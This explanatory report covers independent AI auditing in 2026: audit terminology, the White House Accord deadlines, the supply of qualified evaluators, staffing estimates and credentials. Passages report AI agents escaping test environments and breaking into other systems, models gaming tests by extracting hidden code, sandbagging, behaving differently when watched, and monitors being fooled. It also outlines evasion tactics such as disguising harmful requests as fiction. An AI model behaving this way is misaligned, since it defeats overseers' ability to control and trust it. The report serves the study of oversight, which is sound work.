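# Independent AI auditing and the supply of qualified evaluators and incident investigators

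## What AI audits, evaluations and incident investigations are

Independent AI auditors are qualified outsiders who examine AI systems and the organisations that build or use them. They check a company's claims and conduct against evidence and stated criteria, then report a conclusion that customers, insurers, regulators and the public can use. Financial auditors do much the same for company accounts. AI auditing is still new. Most outsiders who test AI models work only with public products and information. When a company gives them more access, it usually does so under a contract whose terms the public rarely sees. In late 2026, after a run of security incidents, six large American companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

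Companies and journalists use "audit", "evaluation", "assessment" and "investigation" loosely, often for the same piece of work. This can mislead people, because a company can truthfully announce that outsiders evaluated its model even if nobody has audited anything.

### Five activities, one claim

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer a fairly complete set of definitions. The paper has nearly fifty authors, several of whom work for organisations that would do the auditing. By their definitions:

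- **Evaluation** is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it.
- **Verification** is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.
- **Assessment** is the umbrella term for evaluation, verification or both, however rigorous or informal.
- **An audit** is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

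Suppose a company states that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon.

An evaluator measures what the model can do by giving it weapon-related tasks and scoring its answers. Ideally, the evaluator tests both the version on sale and one with most of its safeguards removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A reassuring score is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, and Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to underperform on purpose.

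A verifier needs a statement that can be true or false, and "will not help" is too broad. The verifier therefore breaks it into narrower questions, such as whether the filter the company describes runs on every product through which customers reach the model, or whether the company ran the tests it reports and ran them on the version it released. Even a confirmed claim may be worth little, as in Brundage and colleagues' example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release.

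For that reason an audit also needs criteria, such as the company's own safety policy, the law or good practice in the industry. The auditor of the weapons claim would look well beyond the model's answers and check whether thieves could copy the model and strip out its safeguards, whether staff use an unguarded version internally, and whether managers overrode a warning to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it, which is easy to do when a model has a good refusal rate. They also want every audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, because developers change their systems so often that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. How much confidence a report deserves depends on the auditor's access and methods, which they grade on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

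An incident investigation starts from an event, such as someone getting help with a weapon or an engineer discovering that the filter was off for a month. The investigator has to establish what happened, why the safeguards failed and who knew. Brundage and colleagues have no glossary entry for this work. Their closest term is "event-triggered review", an audit that follows a major training run, a release or a serious incident. The term fits only loosely because, unlike an auditor, who begins with criteria, an investigator may not know at the start which criteria matter and has to work from whatever logs survive. The best-known case of 2026 is the inquiry that followed the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent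 at all* (2026).

Actual engagements often mix these activities. The work of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, closely resembles the weapons example. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in August. This review assesses part of a company's written case, which is much narrower than an audit of the company.

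Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has taken on work closer to verification at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi lists the four claims Apollo will check: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim is specific enough to be disproved, but Apollo will have to run its own tests to check them, so the verification includes evaluation.

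### Who checks, and whom

In a first-party check, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party check, the checker has a direct stake in the result and is usually a customer, such as a hospital trying out a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party check, the checker is an outsider with no such stake. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off between first-party and third-party checks. The company knows the most about its systems but has reasons to rate them favourably, while outsiders are more credible but often see too little to judge the risk.

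An outside assessor is not necessarily a third party in any useful sense. Goodfire, a firm that analyses the inner workings of models, is one of four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November. Yet the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Part of the work is helping debug models during training. This may well make the models safer, but it resembles a first-party check with outside staff, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

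Whom the auditor examines matters just as much. A developer trains a model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, through further training or by adding capabilities such as software tool use. A deployer puts a system to use. Many developers are also deployers, sometimes only internally. The hospital is purely a deployer. It can show an auditor which staff use the chatbot and who reviews the answers, but not what the model learned in training or how well the developer secures it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An audit of the developer, in turn, reveals little about how a particular hospital uses the chatbot.

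Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent and impartial enough to audit, test or certify others. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions a recent certification offer for AI agents that combines an established examination of a firm's controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. A buyer can learn something about the agent from such a certificate, but needs accreditation as evidence that the issuer is competent. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI among the things the field should establish.

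### Why demand rose in 2026

In January, before the year's incidents, Brundage and colleagues argued for outside audits because a developer's own staff have blind spots and the company that decides whether a model is safe to release also profits from the release. They argued that publishing more information would not be enough, because some of the relevant details are legitimately secret and most need an expert to interpret. They also pointed out that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they lack reliable data on the risk.

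That summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed test incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", though that figure is so far only an allegation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes concern over a report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development significantly.

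In September Anthropic responded by promising to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Meanwhile, state and federal legislators were drafting audit bills.

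### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but The National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no government certification. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

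The companies committed to four layers of control. On 3 December, after a meeting with them, the White House announced dates for these layers. Elon Musk's SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the full schedule, which the table below matches to the original commitments.

| Layer | Promise of 29 September | Date announced on 3 December |
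|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
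| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for setting internal minimum standards for the controls, so a company can meet the first deadline by hiring someone to check controls it has not yet set standards for.

The accord and the December statement describe the outsider's job differently, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two descriptions. The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is verification, and an auditor could correctly answer yes about a weapons filter that works exactly as designed but is far too weak. In the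 December statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agree to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuing evaluation of the models themselves.

### Which companies have named an auditor

Two of the six have named outside evaluators and linked them to the accord, but neither has singled out one organisation as its auditor under it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cites the accord and names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, along with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro quotes the company as saying that these efforts support its commitments under the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia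 and SpaceX appear to have named nobody by 6 December.

The blogger thezvi thinks that OpenAI's arrangements plausibly count, but that they fall short of Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. The September text supports that reading because it allows for an "auditor or evaluator", although the December statement mentions only an auditor. Under the definitions above, a group of evaluators, each with a narrow brief, is not equivalent to an audit of the company's controls, and someone would still have to examine whatever the briefs don't cover.

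### What the signatories left undefined

The accord does not define an independent auditor. According to the National Law Review, it also lacks auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods, reporting rules and any duty to publish. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. The December dates did not fill these gaps and created another because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its deadline and wait a year for the report.

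A month earlier, Avani Desai had written that the signatories had promised independent assessments without settling the central questions of who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Customers might still read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

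Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The article's remedies, which include minimum qualifications for assessors and accreditation "where appropriate", would favour firms of that kind. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the remedies but gives little reason to doubt the diagnosis, which anyone can check against a one-page document. The National Law Review makes the same diagnosis.

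Desai also observes that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers use them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test governance, internal controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies a person to judge everything. The supply already looks thin in one respect, since METR is on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's, and four more companies are due to hire by the end of the month. In every arrangement announced so far, the company under examination chose its own examiners. Stricter independence rules would probably rule out some of the few people who can do the work, so the supply of competent people and their independence have to be considered together.

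## How many evaluators there are and where they come from

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the pool of technical experts who could audit the most advanced ("frontier") AI as small. Some work for specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and others for government bodies that test models before release, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

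AI evaluators are hard to count because anyone can call themselves one. California may soon have its own count, since Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September creating a state registry, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). That month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. The number of signatories is only a rough guide to the size of the field, as they included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel.

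METR's growth is the easiest to follow. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 35 in the summer of 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* CNBC (2026) reported that it had somewhat fewer than 50 full-time staff by October. Not all of them evaluate models. In November, METR's website listed at least 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff.

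Even on the most generous reading of these numbers, METR takes about two years to double in size. The length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubled much faster, about every seven months over six years, according to METR research reported by Business Standard. An evaluator's workload doesn't grow at the same rate, but longer tasks take more effort to design and check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

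Funding has grown faster than staff. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. This comparison overstates the growth a little, because donors may pay out the commitments over several years. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, raised $40 million the same month and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

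People in the field disagree about whether money is still the problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that it is, because evaluators need a viable business model. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, says that METR can raise the money it needs but cannot find the people. At the middle of METR's advertised pay range, $71 million would cover about 180 researcher-years of salary, or seven years for 25 technical staff, before benefits and other costs. Both can be right, because donors may be less willing to fund a smaller group without METR's reputation.

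### Where evaluators come from

Most of the experience is in small specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their staff have spent years learning how to draw out what a model can do. They have also built tools that others use, including Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running evaluations, which at least one government unit has adopted. But these groups are too small to cover every subject in an audit, and their small staffs also have to protect very valuable secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

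Start-ups can raise capital from investors and grow quickly, as Vals AI has. But Vals AI specialises in measuring how models perform on tasks in particular industries, which could help a hospital choose a chatbot but would be of little use to someone examining a developer's safeguards. Start-ups can also be bought by the companies they assess. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

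Accounting and consulting firms have far more staff than the specialist evaluators. Their staff know how to handle a client's confidential records and test whether managers follow their own procedures, but they are much less likely to have examined frontier models. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic addresses this by using employees of Faculty, its specialist AI business, who will work inside Anthropic.

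Penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, are an established profession and are well placed to check whether a thief could copy a model. Testing for attacks specific to AI, such as planting harmful examples in training data, requires further skills. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the security testers' findings even when the developer hires those testers separately, so that no problem is missed by both examinations.

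In a small number of collaborations with developers, government institutes have had access to models' written reasoning and internal documents, while most private evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. Brundage and colleagues doubt, however, that most governments can recruit and keep enough experts. The European Union's AI Office seems to be an example. Founders Pledge, which makes grants to nonprofits, says that the office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards and that nonprofits have stepped in to help. One Founders Pledge grant gives FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for a consortium that serves the office. METR also has a technical assistance contract with the office. Nonprofits therefore supply some of the government's capacity, so adding the two together would count that part twice.

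Universities supply new graduates and subject experts such as virologists and psychologists. METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes this spring, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Academics who keep their university posts are harder to use because developers don't schedule releases around the teaching calendar.

Former employees of AI companies know what a normal training run looks like and which internal records to ask for. Barnes, for example, left OpenAI in 2022 to found what became METR. But many former employees own shares in their old employer, which may be hard to sell at short notice while the company remains private. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving people who left recently a narrow technical task on a larger audit led by someone else. This would let audits use their knowledge but would not increase the number of people who can lead one.

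### Pay and recruitment

Salaries at METR, a nonprofit, are closer to OpenAI's than one might expect. METR (2026) advertised technical staff jobs at $285,548 to $503,116 a year and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. OpenAI advertised a safety research post in May at $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

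Stock accounts for most of the pay gap between OpenAI and METR. OpenAI's employees receive stock worth $1.5 million on average, about three times METR's highest advertised salary, and some of its research scientists earn up to $685,000 before stock, according to Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*. METR has no stock to offer. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more company employees would accept this if there were a clear system of regulation, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Business Insider interview. Painter also expects the field to be able to expand very quickly once industry norms or government rules are settled. The hiring that follows the White House accord will be the first large test of that prediction.

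METR hires fairly quickly. Candidates who apply through its general form typically complete one to three work tests and one or two interviews, ideally followed by a trial period of one to four weeks. Because METR is a nonprofit, it can sponsor foreign staff for H-1B work visas without entering the annual lottery. It prefers people who can work at its office in Berkeley, California, which reduces the number of potential candidates.

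The listings also indicate which skills are scarce, and almost any technology company would want people who have them. METR was hiring mainly for the team that runs and improves its existing evaluations, and it valued software engineering and the ability to carry out projects more than research science skills. It required at least eight years of experience for a separate post managing its cloud systems.

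### How much work one deep assessment takes

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best available example of a deep assessment across several companies. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

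To get there, METR had to do several kinds of work:

- It measured what the agents could do, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.
- It collected cases of agents deceiving people or exceeding their permissions, from public documents, from the companies' private reports and from its own tests.
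- It gathered information about how each company used its agents and monitored them, and ran experiments on how far a model's written reasoning can mislead a reader.
- It sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic and try to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents.

The last of these shows roughly how much labour such a test takes. According to METR, the researcher spent three weeks on it and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Had the software also monitored the researcher's notes, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October took two people three weeks, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In these two cases, testing one layer of protection at one company took three to six person-weeks. At that rate, testing four companies would take 12 to 24, and the evaluators would still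 have to do everything else on the list. Even then they would have covered only loss of control. The Frontier Risk Report did not set out to judge how well the companies guard against biological weapons or protect distressed users.

Negotiation adds to the time. METR used an outside law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure the assessment and negotiate the agreements. More recently, Altman promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors on 16 November, just over nine weeks later. Even then, OpenAI and METR had not settled the scope of a second assessment. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October, has described outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman's pledge should already have given them. Such talks may take few person-weeks, but they delay everyone waiting to begin and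 occupy senior people.

METR's publications show how much one organisation of this size can do. Between March and early November 2026, METR published eight reviews, model evaluations and monitoring tests of particular companies, in addition to the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation. All eight concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. Its researchers also had other work, as the November update on model capabilities alone lists 11 contributors.

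### A rough estimate of the staff needed

A simple formula gives the number of full-time assessors that a system of regular audits would need:

**staff needed = companies × assessments per year × person-weeks per assessment ÷ working weeks per person**

The best public figure for person-weeks comes from Apollo Research, which is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 100 person-weeks to examine one broad subject, whether models covertly work against their developer. A full audit would cover more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, social harms such as emotional dependence, and how the company governs itself. If each of these five subjects takes as long as Apollo's, a full audit takes about 500 person-weeks. The assumption that they take equal time is the weakest in the estimate,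 because the subjects overlap and governance may need much less.

The estimate also assumes that an assessor spends 40 weeks a year on audits, after leave, training and administration. It starts with the six companies in the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing slower-moving matters, such as governance and security, in depth once or twice a year. The table applies that frequency to the whole audit.

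| Scenario | Companies | Assessments per year | Person-weeks each | Working weeks per person | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subject, yearly | 6 | 1 | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Full audit, yearly | 6 | 1 | 500 | 40 | 75 |
| Full audit, twice a year | 6 | 2 | 500 | 40 | 150 |
| Full audit, twice a year, more companies | 12 | 2 | 500 | 40 | 300 |
| As above, with half of staff time going to research and negotiation | 12 | 2 | 500 | 20 | 600 |

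A yearly full audit of the six signatories would therefore take about three times as many people as the technical staff METR lists. Auditing twelve companies twice a year would take about 12 times as many, or 24 times if the assessors also kept up the research their methods depend on. These estimates exclude extra reviews after a major release or an incident.

The formula spreads the work evenly over the year, but the six signatories all have to hire an auditor by the same date. If all of them wanted a full audit in the same four months, each would need about 29 people, and together they would need about 175 at once, compared with an average of 75 over the year.

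The total also hides differences between subjects. With full audits of six companies twice a year, each of the five subjects needs 30 people. The accounting firms should have little trouble finding 30 people to examine governance, and there are probably enough penetration testers to examine information security. The supply is likely to run out first for unintended behaviour, which requires people who can study a training run, recognise deception and judge whether the monitoring would catch it. METR's technical staff of about 25 are among the few with that experience, but they already have other commitments, and six of Apollo's people will be busy at OpenAI for months. According to 金融界, METR researcher Neev Parikh says the shortage already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. The next shortage may well be of specialists in chemical and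 biological weapons who also understand AI.

Auditing deployers would need a different workforce. If 1,000 hospitals, banks and other deployers each had a yearly check taking ten person-weeks, the formula would give 250 staff. Much of that work is finding out who uses a system and who reviews its answers, so ordinary auditors could do a large part of it after some training.

### Ways to increase the supply

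Retraining academics would help most in subjects where universities already have the knowledge, such as biological risks and the effects of chatbots on mental health. It would help less in the speciality where evaluators are scarcest. METR's job listings suggest that the immediate need there is for people who can build and run large evaluations quickly. Many academics would have to learn that on the job, from the few people who can already do it and are short of time.

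Brundage and colleagues propose that large professional firms work with specialist evaluators, either in a consortium or through subcontracts, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. This looks like the quickest way to cover more subjects, because the large firm can provide the governance reviewers, project managers and contract lawyers while the specialists test models. In the estimate above, a specialist group that handled only unintended behaviour would supply 30 people instead of 150. But consortia don't create new specialists, which the field lacks most, and three consortia that each name METR as a subcontractor would be relying on the same staff. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in embedded evaluation could add specialists if much of it goes into training people.

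Fellowships and short programmes are cheap by comparison. Founders Pledge granted Apart Research $200,000 to support a six-month task force that tests models for manipulation, which is less than one year of METR's lowest advertised technical salary. But supervising trainees takes experienced evaluators' time. If 25 of them each gave one day a week to trainees, their organisation would immediately lose the equivalent of five full-time people, and would recover that time only if enough trainees stayed. Good trainees are free to leave for an AI company that offers stock as well as a salary.

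Automation could have the largest effect, but that effect is also the hardest to predict. Suppose that testing makes up 60% of a full audit and that AI tools halve the time it takes. The audit would shrink from 500 person-weeks to 350, and the staff needed to audit six companies twice a year would fall from 150 to 105. If the tools did all of the testing, 60 people would still be needed to interview employees, negotiate access and decide what the evidence means.

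Evaluators should measure such savings before counting on them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Today's agents are far better. METR's spring report found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgement or for anticipating an adversary, which is a large part of an auditor's job. Agents also cheat, and in June METR found that OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol did so repeatedly on difficult tests, at times by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. Until evaluators can trust automated checks to catch this, experienced people will have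 to spend part of every assessment reading what the model did.

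## What qualifies an evaluator and how candidates are vetted

Because the White House accord sets no qualifications for auditors, each signatory has to decide for itself who is competent. A competent evaluator can choose a suitable test, run it without the well-known mistakes and recognise when the result is too weak to support a conclusion. Nobody can do this in every subject that an audit of an AI company covers, so a competent team has someone qualified in each one and a leader who notices when one specialist's finding changes the meaning of another's. Brundage and colleagues say a team needs at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

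### The skills an audit needs

Model testers write tasks, get the model to perform at its best and read its transcripts for signs of cheating. Security specialists look for ways to steal the model or tamper with its training data. Biologists and chemists judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, since a programmer may not be able to tell a useful answer from a fluent but useless one. Governance reviewers find out who can delay a release and whether that person has ever done so.

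Everyone on the team has to handle evidence properly. If a tester doesn't record the model version and settings, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the company has since changed the system. Anyone reviewing company records should choose the sample themselves, because a company that picks its own examples can leave out unfavorable ones.

Interviewing is an easily overlooked skill for evaluators. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out an assessment method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed 11 people for one to two hours each and learned that the firm had built the tagging tool because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users,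 who received it poorly, and the firm never deployed it. An accuracy test could have shown that the tool was poor, but not why the firm had built it.

Some interviewees without a technical background struggled with the questions, and one user of the housing system doubted they had helped. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors must be able to rephrase questions for such interviewees, and that training and certification should cover this skill.

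The lead auditor whom Brundage and colleagues propose is also responsible for subcontracted work, because two specialists working separately can miss a serious problem. A biologist might find that a model gives dangerous advice once someone removes its safeguards, but call the risk moderate, assuming outsiders can't get that version. A penetration tester might find that version easy to steal, but call the risk moderate because the safeguards make the model harmless. The lead auditor has to know enough about both subjects to see that each specialist is relying on a protection that the other has found to be inadequate.

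A lead auditor could also lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

### How two professionals would check misuse monitoring

Suppose a company says it monitors its chatbot for misuse. Software flags suspicious conversations, and staff review every alert within a day and close dangerous accounts.

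A technical evaluator would attack the software with several hundred harmful requests, disguising some as fiction and splitting others across several conversations, and count how many it flags. If it flags 90%, the evaluator would report that rate and describe the requests that got through. But they could easily miss that alerts go unread at weekends, or that the company has switched the software off for a large customer.

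An assurance professional would start by obtaining the complete list of alerts, picking a random sample and tracing each alert to the decision staff made about it. They would also check who can switch off the monitoring and whether anyone has. They might find that staff reviewed only half the alerts on time. But the sample contains only conversations the software flagged. If the software recognises only crude requests, skilled attackers can go unnoticed even when staff handle every alert perfectly.

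With these figures, the company would deal with 45% of the harmful requests within a day (half of 90%), assuming that staff treat alerts about them like any others. Neither professional would find this number alone, but together they could measure it directly by sending harmful requests from an ordinary customer account, without warning the reviewers, and timing how long the company takes to close the account.

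Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, argues in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that both groups would have to change to close this gap. Brown wants assurance professionals to go beyond checking processes and AI specialists to read the professional literature on auditing. Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for government-recognised private bodies to check AI systems, so it has a stake in building up the profession.

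### Existing credentials for individuals

ISACA, a professional association whose members include many IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate in May 2025. Candidates have 150 minutes to answer 90 multiple-choice questions (ISACA, 2025). According to *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 46% of the exam covers AI operations, 33% covers governance and risk, and 21% covers audit tools and techniques, such as sampling and collecting evidence. Testing techniques are one of seven topics under operations. If those topics carry equal weight, about six of the 90 questions concern how to test an AI system.

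According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates for the AAIA must already be certified information systems auditors, or hold one of several accounting or internal audit qualifications and work in IT audit or advice. An experienced METR researcher without one of these qualifications couldn't sit the exam. The AAIA therefore adds some knowledge of AI to people who already know how to audit, but does not certify technical evaluators. It could produce certified people quickly, because candidates can book an exam appointment as little as 48 hours after paying.

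ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, is more open. Anyone can take its free training and then a certification exam, according to its Canadian launch announcement. Its full auditor qualification requires a series of exams, and a compulsory foundations course teaches its own scheme of roles, responsibilities and criteria. This is sensible preparation for applying those criteria to, say, a hiring tool, but much weaker evidence that someone could design a test for a new frontier model.

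The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors seems to be at an earlier stage. Its founders, including Brown and Rumman Chowdhury, a former Twitter executive, planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). In June 2025 the association helped host a closed-door conference on AI auditing in Seville. Its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, last updated that April, mentions professional certification but describes no exam. Membership may help auditors meet one another, but it is not in itself evidence of competence.

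The number of people who hold these credentials is hard to find. ISACA advertises that more than 100,000 people have earned its older certificate for security managers, but gives no such figure in its descriptions of the AAIA. ForHumanity (2026) reports more than 3,100 contributors, but this is a count of people who help write criteria and training material, not of certified auditors. IEEE, the engineering association, does publish a registry of the people who hold its AI ethics credential, which a company choosing an auditor can use to check a candidate's claim.

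The descriptions of their certificates that ISACA and ForHumanity give to candidates do not compare audits by certificate holders with audits by other people. Such a comparison would be fairly simple. Organisers could build 20 faults into a practice company, have certified and uncertified auditors examine it, and count how many faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised. Until someone publishes such results, a certificate is best treated as evidence that a person has studied the subject.

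Practical work is probably a better test of whether someone can audit than multiple-choice questions. BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes a program that includes a capstone project as well as an exam, and one of its five courses covers bias, accuracy and the statistics of AI testing. BABL AI sells both training and audits, so it gains if clients value the certificate. But Brown also admits in Fathom's article that clients have no external way of telling which firms can do the work, and that impressive LinkedIn profiles aren't enough to go by.

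Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered system that would suit both kinds of professional. Everyone would pass a foundation level in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation or biosecurity. People without the credential could still do limited technical work on an audit and so learn on the job. The proposal also covers accrediting whole organisations.

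### Whether evaluation is mature enough for an exam

An exam for evaluators needs correct answers, and some researchers doubt that AI evaluation has enough of them. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies the subject, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that a result applies much beyond the specific settings of the test.

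Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching as a result. A candidate could follow every current procedure correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about such a model. Examiners who reward those procedures anyway may teach auditors to trust tests that don't work, and the syllabus could be out of date before the first candidates qualify.

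The same researchers still see some value in evaluation. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluation results some of the best available evidence on model safety.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers a more practical answer. The network includes government bodies from nine countries, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. Its guidance for outside evaluators identifies many mistakes that an examiner could test for today.

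One of the most common and serious mistakes is to adjust a test's instructions using the same questions that produce the final score. If the evaluator keeps rewording the instructions until the model does well, the score partly measures how well the wording suits those questions. As a starting point, the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with four, tune with 150 and keep the other 46 unseen until the end.

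A good candidate should also notice that doing this makes the score less precise. A score of 50% on 46 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which may be too wide to show that one model is more dangerous than another. The network therefore asks evaluators to report uncertainty and, where possible, to work out in advance how many questions they need.

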